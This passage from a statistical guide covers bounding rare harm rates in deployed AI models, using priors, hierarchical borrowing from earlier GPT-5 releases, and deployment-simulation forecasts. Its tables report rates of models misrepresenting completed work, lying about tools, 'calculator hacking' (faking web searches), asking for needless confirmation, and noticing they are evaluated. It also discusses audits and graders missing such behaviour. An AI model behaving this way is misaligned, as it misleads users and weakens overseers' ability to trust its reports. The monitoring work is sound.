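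Under the flat prior, all rates are equally plausible, and the upper bound equals the exact bound at every count. The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to low rates, with a density proportional to 1/√λ. It is attractive because the same rule gives equivalent priors whether the operator works with the rate or, say, its logarithm. Kerman proposed the third prior in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* (2011) so that, once at least one event has occurred, the true rate is about equally likely to lie above or below the observed rate. With the flat prior, 74 percent of the probability lies above the observed rate after a single event. Kerman's argument doesn't apply when no events have occurred, because no rate can be below zero. Kerman accepts that the percentiles are then "essentially arbitrary" unless the prior contains real information.

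The last prior in the table is more informative than its effective sample size of 1,000 turns suggests, because its density is concentrated near zero and a sample with no harmful outputs removes most of the rest. After 100,000 turns without harm, the operator would be 95 percent sure that harm occurs less than once in 30 million turns, a conclusion that no sample of that size can support. Setting both of the prior's parameters to exactly zero doesn't help, because a count of zero then gives no valid posterior, as Semkow (2023) shows in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*.

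Semkow prefers a different prior, which here would be Gamma(1, 1) and would give a posterior mean of 0.5 and an upper bound of 1.50. He chose it because its estimates had the smallest bias and error. But he calculated both by setting the true rate to the observed value, zero, so the estimate closest to zero will always have the smallest bias and error. An operator worried about overlooking harm should not choose a prior on that basis.

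An informative prior can have the same hidden fault. For the contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues suppose that an expert expects the new risk to equal the old one, 0.15 percent, and is 95 percent sure that it is below 0.75 percent. They fit these judgements with a Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior, which carries as much weight as data from 28 patients. After 167 patients without an event, this prior gives an upper bound of 0.11 percent, compared with 1.8 percent from the rule of three. Another 28 patients without an event would have lowered the rule-of-three bound only to 1.5 percent, so most of the difference comes from the prior's tiny first parameter. Kerman found, in a nearly identical example, that two different beta distributions can satisfy the same pair of judgements. For the contrast agent, the second distribution gives an upper bound of about 0.35 percent, three times as high as the first.

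### When the choice of neutral prior matters

More clean turns lower all the bounds but do not bring them proportionally closer. The flat bound is 1.56 times the Jeffreys bound after both 100,000 and ten million clean turns. The ratio shrinks only when events occur, to 1.21 after one event and 1.07 after five.

The choice of prior therefore matters when the tolerance limit lies between the two upper bounds. With a limit of 10 per 100,000 turns and 20,000 clean turns, the bound is 15 under the flat prior and 9.6 under the Jeffreys prior, so the operator could declare the rate acceptable only under the Jeffreys prior. After another 10,000 clean turns, both bounds are below 10 and both priors lead to the same decision. For a graver harm with a limit of 0.1 per 100,000, the operator would need 1.9 million clean turns under the Jeffreys prior and 3 million under the flat prior.

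The choice of prior also matters when the operator compares rates as ratios. Williams and colleagues use the Jeffreys prior to avoid dividing by zero when a type of misbehaviour has no recorded cases. If there are no cases in 200,000 conversations, the Jeffreys prior gives an estimated rate of 0.25 per 100,000, while a flat prior gives 0.5. If the next model's rate were 1 per 100,000, it would appear to have risen fourfold under the Jeffreys prior but twofold under the flat prior.

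The flat prior gives the highest bound in the table, but using a high bound is not always safe. Winkler and colleagues describe a screening programme that had tested about 13,000 newborns for rare metabolic disorders, all correctly negative, when the daughter of one of the researchers tested positive. If the false-positive rate was 3/13,000, the upper bound, the chance that she had the disorder was below 2 percent. With the average rate from a posterior that also used expert opinion, it was about 5 percent. Similarly, an operator that uses the upper bound for its grader's false-positive rate will dismiss too many real harms as false flags. It should use the whole posterior for such calculations and keep the upper bound for questions about how bad the rate might be.

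### How large a sample must be to notice a harm

The rule of three also gives the number of turns an operator needs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a harm at least once. That number is about 3/p, where p is the harm's rate per turn. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 turns requires 300,000 turns, and one that occurs once in 10 million requires 30 million. Williams and colleagues warn that a failure this rare is unlikely to appear in a simulation of a million conversations. The chance that it will is about 10 percent.

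One sighting may not be enough to recognise a type of misbehaviour that nobody has defined. When OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that ChatGPT traffic would contain no new type of misaligned behaviour above a detectable rate. They assumed that their audit would find any type that appeared at least 10 times in the sample, and that there would be at most 10 new types. They allowed a 5 percent chance of missing any type at or above the detectable rate, or 0.5 percent for each of the ten.

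1. Find the expected count μ at which the chance of fewer than 10 occurrences is 0.5 percent. The Poisson distribution gives μ ≈ 20.
2. Divide by the sample size, about 700,000 conversations. The result is 20/700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000.

The expected count has to be twice the required count because a sample often contains fewer occurrences than expected. If the expected count were only 10, the sample would contain fewer than 10 occurrences 46 percent of the time. If there were a single new type and one occurrence were enough for the audit, the calculation would reduce to the rule of three and give 0.43 per 100,000. Requiring ten occurrences raises that to 2.2, and allowing for ten types raises it to 2.9.

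The audit of GPT-5.4's traffic found no new type. This supports the prediction only if the audit catches everything that occurs 10 times, and Williams and colleagues have little evidence that it does. Their audit of a simulated deployment would have caught "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, but they describe this as limited evidence from one fairly common behaviour. At GPT-5.4's rate of 35 per 100,000, it would appear about 250 times in a sample of 700,000. If an audit recognised only half of all occurrences and needed to recognise ten, the detectable rate would double to 5.7 per 100,000. Even with a perfect audit, a new behaviour that occurs 28 times in every million turns (2.8 per 100,000) could go unnoticed.

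### "We have seen none, so it is safe"

A clean record supports this argument only if the grader would have caught the harm. If the grader catches a share s of harmful turns, the upper bound after n turns without a flag becomes 3/(s·n). For 100,000 turns without a flag, the bound is 3.3 harmful turns per 100,000 if the grader catches 90 percent of them, and 15 per 100,000 if it catches 20 percent.

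The turns also have to be independent. Suppose 100,000 turns come from 20,000 conversations of five turns each, and if one reply in a conversation is harmful, all five are. The operator then has only 20,000 independent observations, and the bound is 15 per 100,000. Grading one turn per conversation, as Williams and colleagues do, avoids this problem, but the conversations themselves may not be independent if several users copy the same harmful request from a website.

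Rates can also vary from week to week. If weekly rates follow a gamma distribution whose standard deviation is half its mean, one clean week of 100,000 turns gives an upper bound of 4.5 on the long-run rate. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the bound is 19. Spreading the same number of turns over several weeks brings the bound back towards 3. Semkow argues that an analyst who doesn't know the size of such variation can ignore it when the count is zero, because averaging over the unknown size gives the Poisson result. For variation of this kind, his derivation relies on infinite terms cancelling. His conclusion cannot be right, because variation makes a clean week more likely at any given long-run rate and therefore weaker evidence that the rate is low.

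The argument also assumes that future users will resemble those in the sample. Suppose 1 percent of the sampled turns concern medicines. The operator has seen only 1,000 such turns, and their harm rate could be as high as 300 per 100,000. If medicines grew to a tenth of all traffic, those turns alone could produce 30 harmful outputs per 100,000 turns overall. The record gives no bound on the harm rate for traffic that the sample leaves out. Williams and colleagues found that rates in a typical category varied more between weeks of one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes that OpenAI made during deployment may explain some of this.

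Finding no harmful outputs in tests is even weaker evidence, because test prompts are not a random sample of traffic. Four successive GPT-5 models scored zero for extremist content on OpenAI's set of difficult prompts, yet their rates in real use ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000. Even if the prompts had matched real traffic, a test of 1,000 prompts with no harmful outputs could not have ruled out a rate of 300 per 100,000.

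Operators can also mislead themselves by picking out clean periods after the fact. If a system produces 100,000 outputs a week, a harm with a rate of 3 per 100,000 will be absent about one week in twenty. An operator that tracks twenty such harms will therefore find, on average, one with none recorded each week. The rule of three applies only to a sample chosen before the operator sees the results.

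"Safe" has to mean that the upper bound on the risk is below the tolerance limit. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hospital that moved low-risk heart patients to beds without heart monitors. After six months and 100 patients, none had suffered a cardiac arrest, but the record was still compatible with a risk of 3 percent. For an AI harm with a tolerance limit of 0.1 per 100,000, an operator that grades 100,000 turns a week would need 30 weeks without a recorded event to bring the bound down to the limit, and it may have replaced the model by then.

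## Borrowing from earlier models and related harms

An operator that can't wait 30 weeks for a clean record of its own can use the records of earlier models. Williams and colleagues report how often, per 100,000 turns, four successive GPT-5 models produced nine kinds of disallowed content in real use.

| Harm | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Spread of log rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 | 0.32 |
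| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 | 0.35 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 | 0.60 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 | 0.34 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 | 0.47 |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 0.24 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 | 0.72 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 0.19 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 1.65 |

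The last column gives the spread of the four rates, measured as the standard deviation of their natural logarithms. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so a doubling counts the same whether the rate starts at 5 or at 50. A typical model lies within about 20 percent of the average when the spread is 0.2, within a factor of two when it is 0.7, and within a factor of five when it is 1.6.

The self-harm rate varied little across the four models, while the highest extremism rate was 46 times the lowest. To set a threshold for the next model, the operator has to use the four rates in each row to estimate a distribution for that model's rate.

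### The hierarchical model

A hierarchical model does this in four steps.

1. **Counts given rates.** Model m produces x harmful outputs in t units of exposure, and x follows a Poisson distribution with mean λt, where λ is that model's own rate.
2. **Rates given μ and τ.** Each model's log λ comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. A typical model has the rate e^μ, and τ measures how much models differ.
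3. **Priors on μ and τ.** The operator can leave μ almost free, because even a few models locate the average roughly. The prior on τ needs much more care.
4. **Prediction.** The next model's log rate comes from the same normal distribution. The operator averages over all values of μ and τ, weighting each pair by its posterior probability.

The fourth step produces the meta-analytic-predictive prior for the new model's rate, named after meta-analysis, which combines results from separate studies. Röver and Friede (2025), in *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study*, note that an operator gets the same answer whether it computes this prior first and updates it with the new data later or analyses the old and new data together. Computing the prior first lets the operator record it before release, so the operator can't adjust it afterwards to suit the results.

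The second step assumes exchangeability, meaning that before looking at the counts, the operator has no reason to expect any one model, including the next, to have a higher rate than another. The models' rates can still differ widely, in which case τ is large.

τ is very uncertain with only four models. Even if the four log rates were exact, a 95 percent interval for τ would run from 0.57 to 3.7 times the observed spread, which is 0.11 to 0.72 for self-harm and 0.93 to 6.1 for extremism. Grading more turns would improve the estimate of each model's rate but hardly narrow these intervals, because the sample size for τ is the number of models.

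### Separate, pooled and partly pooled spreads

A shortcut shows how much depends on τ. It treats the published rates as exact and calculates an upper limit that the next model's rate has a 95 percent chance of staying below:

upper limit = exp(ȳ + q · s · √(1 + 1/4)).

Here ȳ is the mean of the four log rates, s is their spread, and q is the 95th percentile of Student's t distribution, which is 2.35 for a spread estimated from four values. The 1/4 allows for uncertainty about the mean.

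For self-harm, ȳ is 1.586 and s is 0.192, so the limit is about 8 per 100,000. For extremism, ȳ is −0.077 and s is 1.647, so the limit is about 71 per 100,000. An operator using that extremism limit would treat a fifteenfold rise from GPT-5.4's rate as normal.

One remedy is to assume that all nine harms share the same τ. The pooled spread is 0.687, and q falls to 1.70 because the spread now rests on 27 independent differences instead of three. The limits become 18 for self-harm, which is too loose given that the rate has never been above 5.6, and 3.4 for extremism, which is too tight because GPT-5.4's rate of 4.6 already exceeds it. Extremism alone supplies 64 percent of the pooled variance, so including it loosens the limit for every other harm. Without it, the pooled spread would be 0.44 and the self-harm limit about 11.

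If an operator had set limits for GPT-5.4 by pooling the spreads of the first three models, the limit for extremism would have been 2.0, less than half of GPT-5.4's actual rate. The model's other eight rates would have been below their limits. With separate spreads, all nine rates would have been below their limits, but the extremism limit would have been 96, which almost no model could exceed.

Partial pooling is a compromise in which each harm has its own τ, but the operator pulls unusual estimates towards a common value. A simple version replaces each harm's variance s² with

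(d · c + 3 · s²) / (d + 3),

where c is the common variance and d is the weight it gets. Matching the scatter of the nine observed variances gives c of about 0.2 and d of about 4. Both limits then come out near 10. For self-harm, that allows for the possibility that four similar rates were partly luck. For extremism, it is a limit that a bad model could actually cross. If the operator had fitted this version to the first three models only, the extremism limit would have been about 8, above GPT-5.4's rate but far below 96.

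### Counts instead of logarithms

The shortcut's main fault is treating 0.1 per 100,000 turns as an exact rate. Williams and colleagues analysed about 200,000 conversations for each of the first three models and 700,000 for GPT-5.4, grading one turn in each. A single event in 200,000 turns would be a rate of 0.5 per 100,000, so 0.1 cannot be the raw rate in a sample of that size. It would fit one event in about a million turns. It would also fit no events in 500,000 turns if the calculation included the half-event that the Jeffreys prior adds, but the paper describes these production rates as raw.

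The difference matters because the logarithm magnifies it. If GPT-5's extremism rate were 0.25 per 100,000 turns, the Jeffreys estimate for no events in 200,000 turns, the separate limit would fall from 71 to 31. If the rate were 0.5, or one event in 200,000 turns, the limit would be 19.

A count model, which uses step 1 as written, avoids this problem because it doesn't take the logarithm of an observed rate. It can therefore use a count of zero, which fits any low rate about equally well. With the stated sample sizes, the published rates correspond to about 11, 11, 10 and 26 self-harm outputs, and about 0, 4, 2 and 32 extremist ones. The table gives approximate upper limits from these counts under three priors on τ, alongside the shortcut's results.

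| Method | Self-harm | Extremism |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, separate spreads | 8 | 71 |
| Shortcut, one spread for all nine harms | 18 | 3.4 |
| Shortcut, partial pooling | 10 | 10 |
| Count model, half-normal prior on τ with scale 0.5 | 8 | 7 |
| Count model, scale 1 | 9 | 12 |
| Count model, scale 2 | 9 | 29 |

A half-normal distribution is the positive half of a normal curve centred on zero, and 95 percent of it lies below 1.96 times its scale. The choice of scale changes the extremism limit fourfold but hardly affects the self-harm limit, because the four counts are compatible with a small τ.

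Most of the drop from 71 to 12 comes from the prior on τ. If the first three samples had each contained a million turns, with one extremist output from GPT-5, the count model with a scale of 1 would still give a limit of 13 or 14. The operator should therefore use counts, but not expect them to determine the spread.

### Choosing the prior for τ

The operator can start by asking what factor of difference between two models would be surprising. With a scale of 0.5, τ is almost certainly below 1, and a typical model then lies within a factor of 2.7 of the average. Röver and Friede call this scale reasonably conservative for treatment effects expressed as ratios. Eight of the nine harms in OpenAI's data fit it well. Extremism doesn't, because a τ of 1.65 or more has a probability of only 0.1 percent under this prior. A scale of 1 raises that probability to 10 percent, so it is safer for a harm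 with a short or erratic record.

A very wide prior can make the limit useless when there are few models, even though it may look more cautious. Röver, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis of aggregate data on clinical events*, use a count model for heart problems in trials of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug. In 15 of the 54 trials nobody had an event, and in another 21 only one of the two groups did. They describe an earlier analysis by Holzhauer that gave the spread of the log rates a half-normal prior with a scale of log 10, or 2.3. That prior is wide, but Holzhauer also had 64 control groups from trials of other drugs, which provided enough data to correct it, as four AI models would not.

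Rules from other fields need checking before use. In *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies*, Menssen, Kneuer and colleagues (2026) study tumours in laboratory rats. For tumours that affect less than a fifth of the animals, they set the prior's scale to half of 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the average proportion affected. At 10 percent, the scale is 1.7. For an AI harm with a rate of 10 per 100,000, the same rule gives a scale of 50. Under that prior, it would be normal for one model to be a billion times as harmful as another.

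The shape of the prior also matters, especially for alarms, which depend on the upper tail. Röver and Friede compared several shapes with the same median. The resulting priors for the new study were almost identical in the middle but had very different tails. The 97.5th percentile was 5.6 times the central estimate with the half-normal shape and 128 times with a half-Cauchy shape, which has a much heavier tail. An operator that copies a "standard" half-Cauchy prior may therefore set a threshold that no count will reach.

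An operator with few models of its own could also borrow evidence about τ from other companies. Drug companies have done something similar for quality limits. In *Historical Benchmarks for Quality Tolerance Limits Parameters in Clinical Trials*, Makowski, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) collected figures from 294 trials at seven companies, partly to help sponsors with few trials of their own. Most values clustered near zero, but a few were very high. For example, the mean share of participants lost to follow-up was 1.78 percent, while the median was 0.80 percent. If AI companies' rates behave similarly, a prior based only on ordinary models will be too narrow. Rates from another company's traffic may also be a poor guide to the average, μ, even where they are a fair guide to how much a rate changes between releases.

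### How much an earlier record is worth

The effective sample size of the prior is usually far smaller than the number of turns behind it. A gamma prior worth *a* events has a variance of roughly 1/*a* on the log scale. Even if the operator knows μ exactly, the next model's log rate still varies around it with variance τ², so the prior is worth at most about 1/τ² events, however much old traffic the operator grades.

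| τ | Most events the prior can be worth | Equivalent turns at a rate of 5 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 500,000 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 80,000 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 20,000 |

With only four earlier models, uncertainty about μ reduces these figures by another fifth, and uncertainty about τ usually reduces them further. In the count model with a scale of 1, a gamma prior with the same median and upper limit would be equivalent to five or six self-harm events in about 120,000 turns, compared with the 58 events recorded in 1.3 million turns. For extremism, the prior would be equivalent to about half an event, compared with 38 recorded.

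This limits what the operator can gain from borrowing. After one week of grading at 100,000 turns a week, an operator will have more information about the new model's extremism rate than all four earlier models provide. For self-harm, the earlier models provide slightly more information than a week of new data. Borrowing is most useful at the very start of a deployment. Later, it is useful only for harms whose rates barely change between models.

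A power prior discounts old data more directly. The operator chooses an exponent between 0 and 1 and raises the likelihood of the old data to that power. For counts, this multiplies the old events and the old exposure by the exponent. GPT-5.4's 26 self-harm outputs in 700,000 turns would give a Gamma(26, 7) prior with an exponent of 1 and a Gamma(2.6, 0.7) prior with an exponent of 0.1. Both have a mean of 3.7 outputs per 100,000 turns, but the second carries as much weight as 70,000 turns of data.

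The difficulty is to justify a particular exponent. Röver and Friede show that, when there is one earlier study and τ is known, the hierarchical model gives the same prior as an exponent of

1 / (1 + 2τ²/s²),

where s is the standard error of the old estimate, here of the log rate. For 26 events, s² is about 1/26. If τ is 0.5, the exponent is 0.07, and 700,000 old turns count as 50,000. With ten times as many old turns, the exponent would fall to 0.008, and they would count as about 54,000. An operator that always uses the same exponent, such as 0.1, would therefore trust a large old record far too much. It is easier to defend a value of τ, because people can compare it with the differences between real models.

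A commensurate prior, which Menssen and colleagues trace to a 2011 paper by Hobbs and colleagues, instead centres the new log rate on the old one and adds a parameter for how far apart they may be. The new data help to estimate that parameter. The more the two models' counts disagree, the larger the estimated gap and the less influence the old record has. A power prior with a fixed exponent cannot adjust like this. Röver and Friede discuss a closely related model in which the old estimate may be biased by an unknown amount. It gives the same result as the hierarchical model if the typical size of the bias is √2 times τ, so τ can also be chosen by judging how much two successive models are likely to differ.

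### A single earlier model

Often there is only one comparable earlier model, perhaps because the company has just entered the market or has changed its product completely. The hierarchical model still works. On the log scale, the prior for the new model then has the old estimate as its mean, and its variance is

s² + 2E[τ²],

where E[τ²] is the average of τ² under its prior. The factor of two appears because both the old and the new model may differ from the average. One model provides no information at all about τ, so its posterior is identical to its prior. For a half-normal prior, E[τ²] is simply the scale squared.

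Röver and Friede apply this to a trial of ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, in children with Alport syndrome, a rare kidney disease. The randomised trial had only 20 children, but observational data covered 70. With a scale of 0.5 for τ, those 70 patients counted as 26, and combining the two sources gave an interval 67 percent as wide as the interval from the trial alone. The 70 patients would have counted as 46 with a scale of 0.25, and as 13 with a scale of 1. In their second example, an earlier heart-failure trial with 3,445 patients counted as 399. Its own estimate was precise, so nearly all the uncertainty came from τ.

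Suppose GPT-5 had been OpenAI's only earlier model. Its self-harm rate of 5.6 is based on about 11 events, so s² is 0.09, and a scale of 0.5 adds 2 × 0.25. The upper limit for the next model would have been about 19, or 3.4 times the old rate. GPT-5.1's actual rate was 5.5, so the limit looks loose in hindsight, but with only one earlier model, the operator would have had no evidence that the self-harm rate would be so steady. If it had applied the same limit to extremism, starting from even one event in 200,000 turns, it would have been relying almost entirely on the prior for τ.

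### Borrowed control groups in toxicology

Toxicologists can kill fewer animals if they borrow control data from earlier studies. A standard cancer study compares several groups of about 50 dosed rats with a group of untreated ones. Menssen and colleagues tested whether old control groups could make up for a smaller new one.

They analysed 18 real studies of a rare thyroid tumour, using the control groups of the other 17 as historical data for each study. When they simply added the old animals to the current control group, study 8 appeared to show that the chemical caused tumours. The estimated risk in one dosed group was 3.25 times the control risk, with a lower limit of 1.07. Yet that group and the study's own control group each had four tumours in 50 rats. The difference arose because only 2 to 3 percent of control animals in the other studies had a tumour, and those animals outnumbered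 the current controls. Discarding the old control groups that differed significantly from the current one did not help, as the estimated ratio rose to 3.98.

The hierarchical approach, which allows for differences between studies, did not produce this false finding. In simulations, Menssen and colleagues also cut the control group from 50 rats to 10 and made up the difference with a prior that includes a small vague component to protect against conflict. In most settings, this design detected a harmful chemical about as often as a full control group without borrowing.

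The results were worse for rare tumours. With a full control group of 50 animals and a tumour rate of only 1 percent among them, all the borrowing methods produced too many false findings. The software also sometimes failed to fit the hierarchical model. Many AI harms occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of turns, so the toxicology results are stronger support for the method in general than for its use at such low rates. AI operators grade far more turns than toxicologists have animals, and the number of events matters more than the proportion, but an operator should still run simulations with its own counts before relying on the prior.

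### Is the next model comparable with the last?

Developers change each new model on purpose, often to reduce the very harms that the operator counts, so it is not a random draw from a population of models. Viele (2026), a statistician at a consultancy that designs trials, explains the risk of borrowing from earlier data in *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026*, which discusses draft rules from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Borrowing improves conclusions when the old and new data match but makes them worse when they don't.

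OpenAI's rates give the objection some support. Of the nine harms, violence rose at every release, while self-harm and non-violent wrongdoing fell at every release. If each harm's four rates were exchangeable, they would rise or fall steadily only one time in twelve, so on average fewer than one of the nine harms would do so.

This is weak evidence of trends because some of the steps are tiny and the nine harms share the same traffic. An operator that expects a trend can add it to the model, but then has to estimate one more quantity from four releases.

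Extremism, hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors also moved together, rising with GPT-5.1, falling with GPT-5.2 and rising again with GPT-5.4. The nine rows are therefore not independent evidence about τ, and the pooled limits above are less certain than they would be with 27 independent differences. An operator can use this pattern by giving each model a shift that related harms share, so that early counts of a common harm inform the estimate for a rare one. At GPT-5.4's rates, 100,000 graded turns would contain about 39 hateful outputs and only five extremist ones, so a general rise would show up first in the hate count. The operator has to choose the group carefully, since violent wrongdoing moved in the opposite direction from these four harms at every release.

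The rates of other kinds of misbehaviour change more from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues give these rates per 100,000 turns for eleven further categories.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 35.2 |
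| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 34.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 8.3 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Mentioning that it is being evaluated | 10.3 | 2.2 |

The changes in this table imply a τ of about 0.6, compared with about 0.3 for the disallowed-content harms other than extremism over the same release. An operator that borrowed τ from those content harms would therefore be too confident about behaviours such as lying about tools, whose rate more than tripled.

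Defenders of borrowing reply that exchangeability describes what the operator knows and does not require the models to be alike. An operator who knows of a relevant difference can include it in the analysis. Yuan, Roberts and colleagues (2025) do this for side effects in drug trials in *Monitoring Adverse Events Through Bayesian Nonparametric Clustering Across Studies*. They divide trials into groups of patients and score how similar each pair of groups is in treatment, dose, age and other features. Similar groups are more likely to share a rate in the model, so they borrow more from each other. In a reanalysis of skin-disease trials, the estimated rate for a group with no recorded side effects moved towards the rates of similar groups instead of staying near zero.

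An AI operator could divide its records in the same way, by product, language, access to tools and type of user. To assess a new coding assistant, it would then borrow mainly from the records of earlier coding assistants. But Yuan and colleagues used judgement to decide how much each feature should count, and their method cannot account for differences that nobody recorded. In their simulations, the method did about as well as a simpler one at deciding when to look more closely at a trial. The extra detail is worthwhile mainly when the old records cover very different uses.

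New data will soon correct a poor prior for a common harm, but for a rare one the correction may take months. The operator can shorten that time by giving the prior a heavier tail or less weight, or by giving more weight to the earlier model most similar to the new one. Viele makes a similar point about trials in children, where data from adults are a better guide to teenagers than to infants.

No adjustment helps when the new model can do something its predecessors could not. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence about sudden, large changes in what a model can do. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so nobody could have predicted its rate from GPT-5's record. The operator can borrow a plausible spread of rates for such a harm from other behaviours, but it needs another source for the average rate.

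## Using pre-release tests to predict the rate after release

Testing the new model before release can provide its average rate of harmful outputs, which earlier models' records cannot. To help set a threshold on a rate, a test result has to be converted into harmful outputs per 100,000 turns of real traffic. Three recent methods estimate quantities that vary in how close they are to this rate.

| Method | What it estimates | Use for a threshold on a rate |
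|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | The new model's rate on the previous model's traffic | Direct, with an allowance for forecast error |
| Extreme-value forecast | The highest chance of harm among many queries | Only if the test queries are a random sample of traffic |
| Importance sampling | The chance of harm for one query | Only after averaging over a random sample of traffic |

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

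Deployment simulation is the method behind the forecasts that Williams and colleagues made for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from the previous model's traffic, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and grade them for the known kinds.
4. Use the share of replies that the grader flags as the forecast rate.
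5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, which gave 60 forecasts to check. The 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best evidence because the team fixed them before looking at the outcomes. It registered a first set before the release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before inspecting the results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

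Using real conversations also makes it harder for the model to recognise that it is being tested, and recognising this could change its behaviour. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it classed 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of the real ones. For conventional tests, the figure was at least 98.9 percent.

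### How accurate the forecasts were

The 60 forecasts have a correlation of 0.91 with the realised rates on a log scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so even a forecast that gets only their rough order right will correlate strongly with the realised rates. For example, across GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that just repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

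The results did not support the main registered hypothesis that the simulation would beat this "same rate as the last model" forecast. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). An earlier version of the analysis was more favorable to the simulation (p = 0.20), partly because someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

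The score measures how improbable the realised counts would be if the forecast were right, so common misbehaviours dominate it. The simulation gained on lying about tools, where it forecast 198 per 100,000 and the realised rate was 207, up from 65 for GPT-5.2. It lost almost exactly as much on fabricated facts, where it forecast 127 and the realised rate was 322. Calculator hacking turned the overall result into a loss, with a forecast of 1.7 and a realised rate of 35.2, proportionally the largest miss. Extremism, with a realised rate of 4.6, hardly affected the result.

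For a rare harm it is more useful to compare ratios. The log error is the natural logarithm of the realised rate divided by the forecast, so an error of 0.7 means that the realised rate was twice the forecast. The root-mean-square (RMS) log error gives its typical size. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, it is:

| Forecast | All 20 categories | Without calculator hacking |
|---|---|---|
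| Deployment simulation | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Same rate as GPT-5.2 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Geometric mean of the two | 0.74 | 0.58 |

The simulation is the least accurate of the three methods when calculator hacking is included and the most accurate when it is excluded. In both columns, the geometric mean is about as accurate as the better of the two predictions it combines, so an operator that has both a simulation and a record of the last model would do well to combine them. These are 20 related categories from a single release, though, and the ranking can change. For GPT-5.2, the simulation's RMS error on the nine kinds of disallowed content was 0.83, while repeating GPT-5.1's rates would have given 0.50.

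Williams and colleagues stress that the simulation did better where it mattered most, in categories whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Its forecast was closer than the old rate in 8 of those 11 cases. But using the old rate means forecasting no change, which is bound to do badly on categories chosen because they changed, and the operator can't know in advance which those will be. The paper's evidence on the direction of change is more convincing. Across the three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and the simulation got the direction right for 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's set of difficult prompts.

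Difficult prompts also predict rates poorly. For each harm, Williams and colleagues fitted a line to the test scores and actual rates of three earlier models, then used it to convert GPT-5.4's score into a rate. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4. Across the nine harms with such a test, the RMS log error was about 1.6, three times the simulation's 0.53.

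To find the source of the simulation's errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but this one did not for the categories with the worst forecasts. They estimate that without this fault the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the simulation used software that differed from what real users' messages pass through, and say they have since fixed this. Differences between the old and new models' traffic contributed less to the errors. They think they could reduce these differences by replaying only the most recent conversations, since rates also drift within a release.

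### Turning forecast errors into a prior

Past errors show how far the true rate may lie from a new forecast. The simplest prior is a normal distribution for the log rate, centred on the log of the forecast, with the RMS log error as its standard deviation σ. The true rate then has a 95 percent chance of lying below

upper limit = forecast × exp(1.645 · σ).

The upper limit is 4.2 times the forecast if σ = 0.87 and 2.5 times if σ = 0.56. In the standard case, a forecast of 5 per 100,000 would have an upper limit of 21 or 12.5 per 100,000, and the chance that the true rate exceeds the tolerance limit of 10 per 100,000 would be 21 or 11 percent. As with τ for earlier models, such a prior provides about as much information as 1/σ² observed events, here 1.3 or 3.2. At a rate of 5 per 100,000, that many events would be expected in 27,000 or 65,000 turns, so one week of grading would provide more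 information than the simulation did.

A better reason to exclude calculator hacking from the forecast errors than its being the worst miss is that its rate depends on how the model uses a browser, which a simulation may reproduce badly. Most disallowed content is only text, and the 27 forecasts for it over three releases support a narrower prior. Their RMS log error was 0.62, which gives a multiplier of 2.8, and the worst underestimate was fourfold. The wider prior is safer for behaviours that depend on tools, even though the forecast for lying about tools happened to be accurate.

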